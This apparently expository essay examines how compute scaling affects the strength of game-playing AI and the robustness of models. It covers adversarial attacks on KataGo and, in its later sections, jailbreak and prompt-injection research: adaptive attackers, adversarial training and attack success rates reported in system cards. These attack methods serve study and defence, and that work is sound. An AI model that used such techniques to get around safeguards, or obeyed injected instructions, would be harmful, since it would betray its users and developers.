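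The computing power used by chess programs grew by about 38% a year. At 242 points per tenfold increase, that comes to about 34 points a year, and the programs actually gained nearly 38. Most of the data before 2006 come from games against humans, whose computing power was not growing, so steady growth in the programs' computing power was enough to take them from novice level past the world champion.

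The slope for chess looks fairly reliable. Deep Blue's engineers assumed a gain of 200 rating points for a tenfold increase in speed when they planned the hardware to beat Kasparov. Stockfish's match against a slower copy of itself, in which only speed differed, gives 241 points for the same increase.

The percentages are much weaker evidence. Compute and methods both improved over the decades, so fitting a line to the results attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their compute share includes the changes in algorithms needed to use the hardware. For chess, they also measured compute in positions per second, so a program rewritten to run faster on the same machine counts as having more compute. Stockfish's neural network made it stronger but halved its speed, so adding it would count as a loss of compute. The 12% left for everything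 other than compute also seems too low, given that a modern program could have matched Kasparov on a 1994 home computer.

In Go, better methods account for only part of the half of the variation that compute leaves unexplained. The ratings come from games against humans, often with a handicap, and any error in converting those results to Elo adds variation that compute can't explain. But changes of method were clearly important. Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on the moves that have done best in many trial continuations, brought a sharp improvement in 2006. Two years later, the developers of the Go program MoGo ran the new method on supercomputers. By Thompson and colleagues' rough estimate, AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue, but it also evaluated positions with neural networks. Because the largest increases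 in compute came together with new methods, the percentage of variation explained by compute can't separate their effects.

### Draws and perfect play

A perfect opponent limits the score that compute can win, although the ratio rule predicts that enough compute brings the expected score as close to 100% as one likes. Every finite board game without chance or hidden information has a perfect strategy, and an opponent who plays it cannot do worse than the result of perfect play by both sides. In Jones's Hex matches, each pair of agents played both colours, so two perfect players would each win half the games. A rival with a million graphics cards could expect no more than half the points against the agent that trained for three hours on one. In Connect Four, Neumann and Gros found that improvement flattened in the same way once their agents came within 10 Elo points of a program that solves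 the game exactly.

A weaker player's best defence in a board game is to reach the level at which it stops making losing mistakes, which doesn't require matching the leader's compute. Reaching that level takes more compute in larger games, seven times as much for each step up in board size in Hex, and this gives the side with more compute a greater opportunity to win.

In chess, the limit is probably a draw. Silver and colleagues cite the common but unproven belief that perfect play by both sides leads to one. Suppose an opponent makes a losing mistake in 10% of its games and draws the rest. Even a player who punishes every mistake then wins 10% of the games and draws 90%, which is 55% of the points and a lead of only 35 Elo points. A thousand times more compute would not raise that score if the opponent's rate of mistakes stayed at 10%.

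That rate can change. A stronger player can steer the game into complicated positions where mistakes are more likely, and extra search may help it find them. Organisers can also make mistakes more likely through their choice of starting position. The 2016 computer championship used many openings that favoured one side, and both AlphaZero and Stockfish lost more games from them. This is one reason the measured gap between two versions of Stockfish depended so heavily on the choice of openings.

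Draws also hide some improvement. Because 839 of their 1,000 games were drawn, AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish was only 52 Elo points, though the gap in how well the two programs evaluated positions may have been much larger. No one knows how much stronger the best chess programs could get, because the game is unsolved and there is no perfect player to measure them against.

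## Why superhuman players can still be beaten

A player's **exploitability** is its weakness against the opponent best suited to beat it. It equals the best score any strategy can get against the player, minus the score that strategy's side would get if both sides played perfectly. A player with an exploitability of zero does at least as well on average, against any opponent, as it would if both sides played perfectly.

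In rock-paper-scissors, a player's rating can rise while the worst case stays the same. Elo ratings count a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Against ten opponents, of whom six always play rock, three always play scissors and one always plays paper, a player who always chooses scissors scores 25%. Switching to paper raises the score to 65%, a gain of about 300 Elo points relative to this group. But an opponent who knows the player's choice wins every game both before and after the switch, so exploitability stays at ½, the maximum. A player who picks at random scores only 50% against the group but has an exploitability of zero.

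Nobody can calculate the exploitability of a Go program, because Go has about 10^172 possible positions. Researchers instead train an opponent to beat the program. The best possible opponent would do at least as well, so the trained opponent's results give a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

### An opponent trained against KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero did.

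Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. Because the attacker began with random play, which almost always loses to a strong program, it first trained against an early version of KataGo without search. It moved on to a stronger opponent each time it won often enough.

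The first successful attack took 20 GPU-days (one V100 graphics processor running for 20 days), or 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. When KataGo played without search, the attacker won 99.9% of games by luring it into passing, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The team then added a rule to stop KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

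Training against the repaired program produced a different attack. The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. Training this attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, which Wang and colleagues put at 14% of KataGo's training compute. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) later estimated 10%. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits (steps of the tree search) per move, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

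The attacker beats KataGo but is so bad at Go that it loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

### What more search and more training did

Extra search helped KataGo, but slowly. It won 2.7% of games at 4,096 visits, 18% at one million and 28% at ten million, although Wang and colleagues played only 50 games at each of the two higher settings. These win rates imply that searching 2,400 times as much added about 460 Elo points, or 135 for each tenfold increase. If the gains continued at a similar pace, KataGo would need very roughly 15 to 50 times as many visits as the highest setting to win half the games. Ten million visits already take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

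The attacker used only 600 visits, and more search did not improve its results. Its advantage came from training against this particular opponent.

KataGo seems to have had different weaknesses at different stages of training, so more training did not simply remove them. The finished attacker did well against a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but poorly against an even earlier one. Attackers that beat the earliest version did poorly against later ones.

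### Other programs and human players

Without retraining, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but an ordinary player of the attacker's strength would probably win almost no games.

People have had much more success. A Go expert on Wang's team studied the attacker's games, then used the same strategy without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. With that handicap, a human professional would beat practically any opponent. Other players have since used ring attacks against several more programs, including the closed-source FineArt.

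The method is still being discussed. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report, the professional Ke Jie said in a livestream that deliberately chaotic play can beat the best Go programs even with a nine-stone handicap in their favour. He added that he would have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about the flaw when he played it. His claim about AlphaGo is an opinion that nobody can now test against the version he faced.

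Ordinary good play is much less effective against KataGo. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026. Shin had spent months studying the program and avoided risky fights, but he also had a two-stone handicap in his favour, worth about 18 points. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* quotes him as saying before the match that humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game". Shin needed two stones from KataGo, while someone using its weakness could give it nine and still win. These handicaps are only roughly comparable because the matches used different versions of KataGo.

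### Three attempts at a defence

Tseng and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original attack, tested three ways to protect a Go program. They trained new attackers against each protected version.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions in which a ring attack was under way, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues trained it for another 1,155 GPU-days, after which it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Another attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 version. After the developers added positions from its games to KataGo's training, its win rate fell to 3% against the May 2024 version. Tseng and colleagues then retrained an older attacker for 293 GPU-days, and it won 75%. KataGo's training had used about 8,000 GPU-days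 between the December 2023 and May 2024 versions.

They also found an attack that doesn't use a ring. KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then prevents it from recapturing. This "gift attack" won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, a setting at which it is also stronger than human players, until the developers added positions from this attack to its training data too.

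The team also tried a more systematic defence, which alternated between training KataGo and training a new attacker. In each of nine rounds, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The final version beat every attacker it had practised against, but it was weaker at ordinary Go and lost 66% of its games to the original KataGo. A new attacker still won 59% of games against it at 4,096 visits. Extra search was an effective defence against two other attackers, which were trained without access to the intermediate versions. Their win rates fell from 81% and 91% at 512 visits to 4% and 5% at 4,096.

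The third defence changed the *network design*. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs probably all use convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbouring areas of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging groups that fails on large ones. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, but the same kind of attack still beat it.

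| Defence | Compute for the defence | Extra compute for the new attacker | Attacker's win rate at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions (May 2024) | A few tenths of a percent of self-play games | 293 GPU-days | 56% |
| Nine repeated rounds | 282 GPU-days, plus about 4,100 for practice attackers | 1,005 GPU-days | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 563 GPU-days, from scratch | About 410 GPU-days | 78% |

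The attackers' figures leave out earlier training, since each started from an attacker that had already been trained for thousands of GPU-days. The transformer is also a weaker test of superhuman play, since the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, rates it just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits.

Tseng and colleagues also compared these results with how quickly a program improves against a copy of itself when it searches more and the copy does not. Against the strongest attackers, the defended programs needed more extra search to catch up than that rate would suggest. Extra search therefore helps less against an opponent that has found a weakness than in an ordinary match.

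### Why self-play leaves gaps

If neither copy in self-play ever builds a large ring around a living enemy group, misjudging such rings never loses a game, so training doesn't correct the mistake. Ten times as much self-play mostly produces more games of the same kind. Search uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches, so the mistake probably persists until search reaches the capture itself.

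Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the likely cause, because the weakness appears in many programs that learned this way and persists when the type of network changes. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid it. Positions missing from training cannot fully explain the weakness, because the retrained versions of KataGo saw many rings and still misjudged new ones with a slightly different shape inside. The networks seem to have learned particular examples without the general rule, whereas a person who understands one ring attack can defend against practically all of them.

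Self-play sometimes leaves a program less exposed. Wang and colleagues cite proofs that idealised forms of self-play converge on an unexploitable strategy, though a real program trains for a limited time with a limited network. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes a program for Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, that became harder to exploit with more self-play using the same method. Opponents trained to exploit it won about 1.0 units per round against the version trained for 10,000 steps and about 0.25 against much later versions, although better exploiters might have won more.

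### Does the cycle disappear near the top?

Before the KataGo attacks, researchers had a theoretical reason to expect strong players to be safe from much weaker ones. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) describes the strategies in a game as forming a spinning top. Height represents overall strength, and width represents how many strategies at that level beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everyone. It is wide in the middle, where many strategies counter one another, and narrow again near perfect play.

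A proof shows that the middle is wide. Two Go players could use their opening moves to signal which strategy each is following, then arrange the result according to a list agreed in advance. The board has enough room for such signals that Go must contain a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, in which each beats the one before and the first beats the last. These strategies are weak, and no one trying to win would play them.

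The narrow tip is a hypothesis. Czarnecki and colleagues tested it by creating about 1,000 players per game, using tree search with different depths and random choices. For Go, they used a 3×3 board. Cycles were most common among players of middling strength and quickly became rarer towards the top, though some remained there.

The KataGo results contradict the simplest version of the theory, in which every player in a higher layer beats every player in a lower one. Czarnecki and colleagues also propose a looser grouping. They find the mixture of strategies that no opponent can beat on average, put every strategy in that mixture into the top group, and repeat the process with the rest. If the only players were KataGo, the attacker and an amateur, the mixture would need all three, so KataGo and the amateur would be in the same group.

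The theory could still be right if KataGo, though far above human level, is far below perfect play. But nobody knows how far a Go program is from perfect play, so we can't use the theory to tell when a program has become safe. The test was also unlikely to find a player like Wang's attacker, because its players varied in search depth and luck, and none had trained against a particular opponent. Czarnecki and colleagues themselves warn that a learning algorithm trained to beat certain opponents may find a strategy that beats them but is very weak overall.

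### Public matches and leagues of exploiters

OpenAI Five, a program that plays the team video game Dota 2, faced many human opponents. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) describes ten months of training, in which the program played 80% of its games against the current version of itself and 20% against older versions. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0. OpenAI then opened it to the public for four days to find out whether creative players could exploit it consistently.

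OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. People abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, sometimes before play began, but its win rate without those games was still 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams accounted for its 42 losses, so at least one beat it more than once. Czarnecki and colleagues list the exploits that human players found in OpenAI Five as an example of weaknesses that remain after large-scale training.

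The matches show that few teams could find a winning method within four days, in a version of the game limited to 17 of its 117 characters, but not how a trained attacker would have done. A longer public trial in Generals.io, an online strategy game, gave a similar result. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a program trained by self-play alone held first place on the public ranking for two months. Human opponents had more time to adapt, but a ranking measures average results, and KataGo had been in public use for years before anyone found the ring attack.

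DeepMind used a different method to train AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II. It trained a league of agents, including *exploiters* dedicated to finding weaknesses in the others. The main agents then had to learn to beat these exploiters. This is a qualitative upgrade because it changes which situations appear in training. Adding compute to ordinary self-play would not introduce such opponents.

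The spinning-top theory explains why a league should help. If the training population includes every strategy in one of the theory's groups, a new strategy that beats them all must belong to a higher group. In simulations by Czarnecki and colleagues, small populations kept cycling through strategies, but populations above a critical size almost always reached the strongest ones. That size is unknown for a game like StarCraft, and each added opponent takes more compute.

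Training against populations of opponents also did better in direct measurements. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares an agent trained in a single-player setting with agents that started from it and then trained against such populations. New exploiters had more success against the single-player agent than against nearly all the others. The population-trained agents also received extra training, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the method from that of the added compute.

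### How much access an attacker needs, and whether patches work

Defenders of self-play can reply that these attacks require unusual access. Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any position as often as they liked, and KataGo never changed during the attack. An opponent who plays a secret program once can't study its network or practice against a fixed copy. People also used KataGo publicly for years without a known ring attack, which suggests that the weakness was hard to find by hand.

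That protection mostly disappears once someone has found an attack. The expert on Wang's team needed only game records to learn the attack, which also worked on programs it had not been trained against. Someone can therefore develop an attack on a public program and use it against a private one trained in a similar way.

The evidence on patches is more mixed. Defending against a known attack takes less compute than training a new attacker. In the repeated rounds, retraining KataGo took an average of 31 GPU-days, and training each new attacker took more than 500. But the defender has to stop every attack, because a single one that works is enough to beat it. Patches did make attacks harder, and Wang and colleagues think that far more training against attackers might make exploiting KataGo take too much compute to be practical, though nobody has shown how much training would be enough. A failed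 attack is also weak evidence of safety, because progress in training an attacker is hard to predict. The original attacker improved little for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a method that worked against deep search.

Tseng and colleagues suggest a defence that keeps updating while attackers are learning, which would remove the fixed target. Shin's first game against KataGo shows that preparation can fail even when the program has not changed. He said its unusual second move, which he judged slightly bad, made a month of preparation useless. He lost that game but won the next two.

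## Whether more compute makes a model harder to fool

An image classifier can label nearly every ordinary photograph correctly and still mislabel a horse after an attacker slightly changes the pixels. Language models have similar weaknesses. In a *jailbreak*, a user words a request so that the model gives help its developer wants it to refuse. In a *prompt injection*, an outsider hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads while working for someone else. A model's **robustness** is how well it performs on inputs chosen to make it fail. Developers can put compute toward robustness by building a larger model, training the model on attacks, or letting it reason longer before it answers.

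### Larger models

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, came close to isolating the effect of size. They used the Pythia language models, which were all trained on the same collection of about 300 billion tokens, so training compute rose in proportion to the number of parameters. The models they tested ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They trained each one further to classify texts, for example as spam or ordinary email, and then attacked it. They measured the attack success rate only on texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack, because otherwise a small model's ordinary mistakes would look like a lack of robustness.

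The results varied widely by task. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no difference. In Qwen2.5, a newer model family, larger models seemed more robust when judging whether an answer was harmful, but not when detecting spam.

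Qwen2.5 chat models refused harmful requests under attack more reliably with each step up in size. But Howe and colleagues think this is probably because the models' developer had already given them safety training. Even where size helped, the returns were low. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk on early results from the same project, Gleave (2024) said it took a roughly thousandfold increase in model size to cut the attack success rate on spam from around 90% to 10%.

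Extra compute helped the attacker much more predictably. If *p* is the attack success rate and *A* the compute spent on the attack, the results roughly follow

p / (1 − p) = k · A^a

where *k* and *a* depend on the model and the task. The odds of success therefore rise as a power of the attacker's compute, just as a board-game player's odds of winning rise as a power of its compute relative to the opponent's. The difference is that a board-game player can restore the odds by training a larger network for longer, whereas a larger language model does not reliably do so.

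Attacking a larger model takes more compute in absolute terms, because the attacker has to run the model, or something like it, at each step. The defender needs the same extra compute for every ordinary query.

### Training on attacks

In **adversarial training**, developers train a model on inputs made to fool it, so that it learns to resist them. The standard objective is

minimise over θ: average of [ maximum over δ of loss(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

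Here *x* is an input such as an image, *y* is its correct label, θ stands for the model's parameters, and δ is a change the attacker is allowed to make. The inner maximum represents the attacker's search for the change that raises the loss most. The outer minimum represents the developer's adjustment of the parameters so that even the worst change does little damage. Adversarial training therefore lowers the average worst-case loss, rather than the average loss on unaltered inputs as in ordinary training.

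Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with a short search for a damaging change to the input. With a typical ten-step search, each training step takes about nine times as much compute. Switching to this objective is a qualitative upgrade, but running more of the same training afterwards counts as scaling compute alone.

The usual test is CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as horses, ships and trucks. An attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The best classifiers get almost 100% of the unaltered images right. Their *robust accuracy*, the share they still get right under attack, rose from 44% to 71% in about six years, according to *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023).

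Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 classifiers that differed in size, training data and the strength of the attacks used in training. Among the best results at each level of compute, robust accuracy grew as compute to the power 0.01. With that exponent, raising robust accuracy from 60% to about 61.4% takes ten times the compute, and raising it from 60% to 70% would take about five million times. The five-million figure is only an illustration, because the runs covered a hundredfold range of compute and the exponent is rounded. The team also scored 3.6 points below a published result when using the same recipe, so a better implementation might have produced a different curve.

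In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) fitted a formula with a floor, like the Chinchilla one, and added a term for the quality of the training images, most of which came from an image generator. They used the fit to choose a better balance between model size and data. Their best classifier reached 74% robust accuracy, three points above the previous record, after training on 300 million generated images with more than 10^21 operations. But the formula predicts that robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off near 90%. They estimate that matching human performance would take about 10^30 operations even with unlimited training images, which is roughly a billion times their own largest run and 50,000 times the training of GPT-4.

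They then tested people on the attacked images that had fooled their best model. From this small study, they estimate that people also level off at about 90%, because roughly a tenth of the attacks change the image so much that the original label no longer fits. The objective still counts *y* as correct for those images, so the test marks a sensible answer as wrong. The plateau is largely due to this fault in the test, and no amount of compute should be expected to get past it. The gap between 74% and 90% is a real weakness, and compute alone closes it extremely slowly.

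Scaling has worked better on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes. *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*, by Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, cites a 2024 project that increased both model size and training data. Robust accuracy rose by more than ten percentage points, to 71%, although the attacker could change each colour value by only half as much as in the CIFAR-10 tests.

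### What doubling the defence costs an attacker

Adversarial training also works on language models. Howe and colleagues attacked each model, added the attacked texts to its training data, trained it again and repeated this. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought models of every size below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute to reach a given attack success rate.

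The team calculated how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate. At every model size, doubling the compute used for adversarial training less than doubled the compute an attacker needed. If each doubling raised it by half, for example, then after ten doublings the defender would be using 1,024 times as much compute as at the start, and the attacker would need only about 58 times as much. The attacker therefore gains when both sides double their compute, whereas two players in the board-game experiments kept the same odds when both doubled theirs.

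The defender also starts at a disadvantage. In his 2024 talk, Gleave said that defence took orders of magnitude more compute than attack. But the attacker's figure is for a single input, whereas the defender runs adversarial training once to protect every input. An attacker who wants ten thousand successes needs ten thousand times as much compute, unless one attack works repeatedly.

For a given amount of adversarial training compute, larger models tended to take more compute to attack. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, attack could eventually require more compute than defence, but this extrapolates from models far smaller than today's largest.

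Larger models were also better at resisting attacks that differed slightly from those in training. When the researchers moved the attacking text a short way within the message, large models kept most of their protection, more than small ones did. When they moved it much further, training did not reliably protect any model. Similarly, the retrained KataGo still misjudged slightly altered ring attacks.

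### Longer reasoning

In January 2025, Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI reported tests of o1-preview and o1-mini, two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They varied how much the models reasoned and did not train them against the attacks. In one group of tests, a model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker tried to make it answer "42". For any fixed amount of attacker effort, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. The same happened in most tests where the attacker planted instructions in web pages.

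In some tests, the attacker's success rate rose as the model reasoned more, and then fell. When the attacker wanted the correct answer multiplied by seven, for example, a model that barely reasoned failed to carry out the request.

Forty human testers also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest. The average stayed at about 16 at the three levels in between.

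Extra reasoning did little against requests for harmful information. An automated attacker that rewrote its request after each failure succeeded within a few attempts at every reasoning level. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous rules. Once the attacker removes the obvious bad intent from a request, answering it may not break any rule. To respond safely, a model has to tell instructions from other text, know a clear set of rules and apply them to unusual cases. Longer reasoning helps a model apply the rules, but it does not make vague rules clearer.

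More reasoning also helped little with altered images. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that an OpenAI model with vision misclassified 46% of a set of attacked photographs, and that the most reasoning tested reduced this only to 39%. They propose that longer reasoning protects a model only if its training has prepared it for something like the attacked input. A model that cannot make out an altered picture gains little from thinking about it for longer. When they gave an attacked photograph of a weevil to a model with a robust vision component, its reasoning mentioned the insect's long snout 28 times. The same model without that component mentioned the snout four times, concluded that it was absent and gave the wrong answer.

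McDonald and colleagues compared three related models with no, light and extensive adversarial training. They increased inference compute crudely, by repeating an instruction to resist the attack up to five times, and counted the search steps an attacker needed to fool each model. When the attacker could make large changes to the image, the count rose from 25 to 63 for the model with extensive training but only from 6.2 to 7.4 for the model with none. With smaller changes, which kept the image closer to an ordinary one, the lightly trained model also improved noticeably, from 19 steps to 27.

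They then tested the effect of written reasoning on 200 photographs, in both normal and attacked versions:

| Model | Adversarial training | Normal images, without → with reasoning | Attacked images, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Extensive | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% |
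| Llama-3.2-Vision (90 billion parameters) | None | 63.5% → 68.5% | 27.0% → 27.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL (72 billion parameters) | None | 57.0% → 67.5% | 13.0% → 18.0% |

The two large models chose from 1,000 possible answers and the others from 30, so only the changes within each row are comparable. Size did not make up for a lack of adversarial training. The contrast among the three smaller models is weak evidence on its own, because with reasoning the untrained model got 13 more attacked images right and the lightly trained one got 19 more. The search-step experiment supports the hypothesis much more strongly.

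Reasoning also gives attackers something new to exploit. McDonald and colleagues cite a finding by Wu and colleagues (2025) that more inference compute can increase risk when outsiders can read the reasoning or the model acts autonomously. This may be because longer reasoning has more places for a secret or a harmful detail to appear, even if the final answer is safe. Zaremba and colleagues also found that attackers could sometimes make a model, particularly o1-mini, more vulnerable by getting it to reason less.

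### Fixed and adaptive tests

A test with a fixed list of attacks usually overstates robustness. In the adversarial training objective, the attacker picks the most damaging of all permitted changes. In a fixed test, it can pick only from the list, so the worst case it finds is usually milder than the true one. The developer may also have trained the model on the listed attacks or very similar ones. In an *adaptive* test, the attacker sees how the defence responds and changes the attack.

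Zaremba and colleagues tested both fixed and adaptive attacks, using harmful requests from the same benchmark. Against a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks, robustness rose almost steadily as the model did more reasoning. More reasoning hardly slowed an automated attacker that learned from its failures, though the ambiguous rules explain some of the difference. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to break twelve published defences. Against most of them, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the original tests of most of the defences had found attack success rates near zero.

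### Scale or targeted work in 2026

Developers now publish robustness figures in *system cards*, the safety reports released with new models. The figures depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets, so only results from the same test are comparable.

In late 2025, Anthropic tested its Claude browser agent, which operates web pages for a user, against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts in each environment. Without added safeguards, 13.8% of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded, compared with 12.0% on Haiku 4.5, from the company's line of smaller models, and 8.0% on Opus 4.5. With improved safeguards, the rates fell to between 1.4% and 2.4%, so every model with them was more secure than Opus 4.5 was without them.

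A later test shows a larger difference between models. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports from the May 2026 system card for Opus 4.8 that, without safeguards, 50.7% of individual attacks succeeded against Sonnet 4.6, compared with 31.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Mythos Preview. This is some of the better evidence that newer, more capable models are harder to fool even without safeguards. But the effect of scale can't be separated from that of targeted training, because the models may have been trained on attacks. Safeguards reduced the rate for Opus 4.8 to 0.5%, and also turning off its written reasoning reduced it to zero, so longer reasoning did not help in this test.

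According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), the chance of a successful injection within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. But a new generation can also bring almost no improvement. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 20.8% on the same benchmark, and its successor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in a separate browser test of 129 scenarios. It also notes that OpenAI had said the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

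GPT-5.6 Sol did much better against jailbreaks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from each of four leading models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 withstood every attack in the test, and the testers found no general-purpose jailbreak for either model that would cost less than about $14,000. Breaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro took under $300. GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore among the hardest models to jailbreak, yet it was ten times as likely as Opus 5 to follow injected instructions. A model's overall scale cannot explain why it is strong against one kind of attack and weak against another.

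Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a similar contrast. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that a jailbreak takes five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Across models, scores on capability benchmarks explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. For some models, the time needed for a jailbreak rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, though Davies's team eventually broke every system it tested. He concluded that the improvement was "driven by effort and investment, not model capability".

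Benchmark capability is an imperfect stand-in for compute, and the companies with the most compute may also invest the most in security. Targeted security work also uses compute, to generate practice attacks and to run separate models that check requests and answers. More compute can make this work more effective. More adversarial training steadily improved robustness, while increasing model size without it often helped little.

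Gleave has become more optimistic about defence since his 2024 talk, in which he called the balance "very offense dominated". In July 2026, The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* described him as relatively optimistic that careful deployment can contain the risk of terrible misuse. It attributed the change to reasoning models, new ways to monitor their written reasoning and internal states, and the strong results of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse.

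## What repeated attempts achieve, and what they cost

An attacker whose jailbreak or injected instruction fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The simplest way to scale compute alone is to run the same attack more often. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and 1,000 attempts almost always do. When the chance of success per attempt, *p*, is small, it takes about 0.69/*p* attempts to have a 50% chance of at least one success, so an attack that is ten times less likely to work needs ten times as many attempts.

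### Layers and defences that learn

Suppose an attack has to pass three independent layers of defence and gets past each one 10% of the time. It passes all three in one of every thousand attempts on average, so the attacker needs about 690 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. If the defender adds one more layer of the same quality, the attacker needs about 6,900, ten times as many.

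The multiplication applies only if every failure sends the attacker back to the start. An attacker that can keep its progress, as an intruder in a computer network often can, needs an average of ten attempts per layer. That makes an average of 30 attempts for three layers, compared with 1,000 if it has to start again after each failure.

A defence that learns can limit the attacker even more. If *p* starts at 1% and halves after every 50 attempts, the first 50 attempts produce 0.5 successes on average, the next 50 produce 0.25, and the average total never exceeds one. The chance of at least one success is 39% after 50 attempts and 53% after 100. It never rises above about 63%, which is the chance the attacker would have after 100 attempts if *p* stayed at 1%.

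The attacker's chance of success depends heavily on how fast the defence learns. The probability that every attempt fails is roughly e^(−S), where *S* is the sum of the success probabilities of all the attempts. If *S* has a ceiling, the attacker's overall chance stays below 100% however many attempts they make. Suppose instead that the success probability of each attempt, *p*, halves after the first 50 attempts and again each time the total doubles. *S* then grows slowly but without limit, and the attacker reaches a 90% chance after about 7,600 attempts, compared with about 230 against a defence that did not learn.

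Penalties for failure also limit the attacker's overall chance of success. If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and each failure has a 5% chance of locking the attacker out permanently, the chance of ever succeeding is 17%, even with unlimited compute.

Attempts are often not independent either, because whatever stopped the first one may stop the rest. If each attempt succeeds 2% of the time against half of all targets and never against the other half, the average *p* is still 1%, but 1,000 attempts on each target will break only half of them.

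### Language models that try again

Differences in difficulty explain much of the result when a language model gets many attempts at a set of problems. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested repeated attempts with models that are now old. One of them, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, fixed 15.9% of the real software faults in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. The best system limited to one attempt fixed 43% at the time. If every fault had had a 15.9% chance of being fixed on each attempt, ten attempts would have fixed 82% of them and 250 nearly all.

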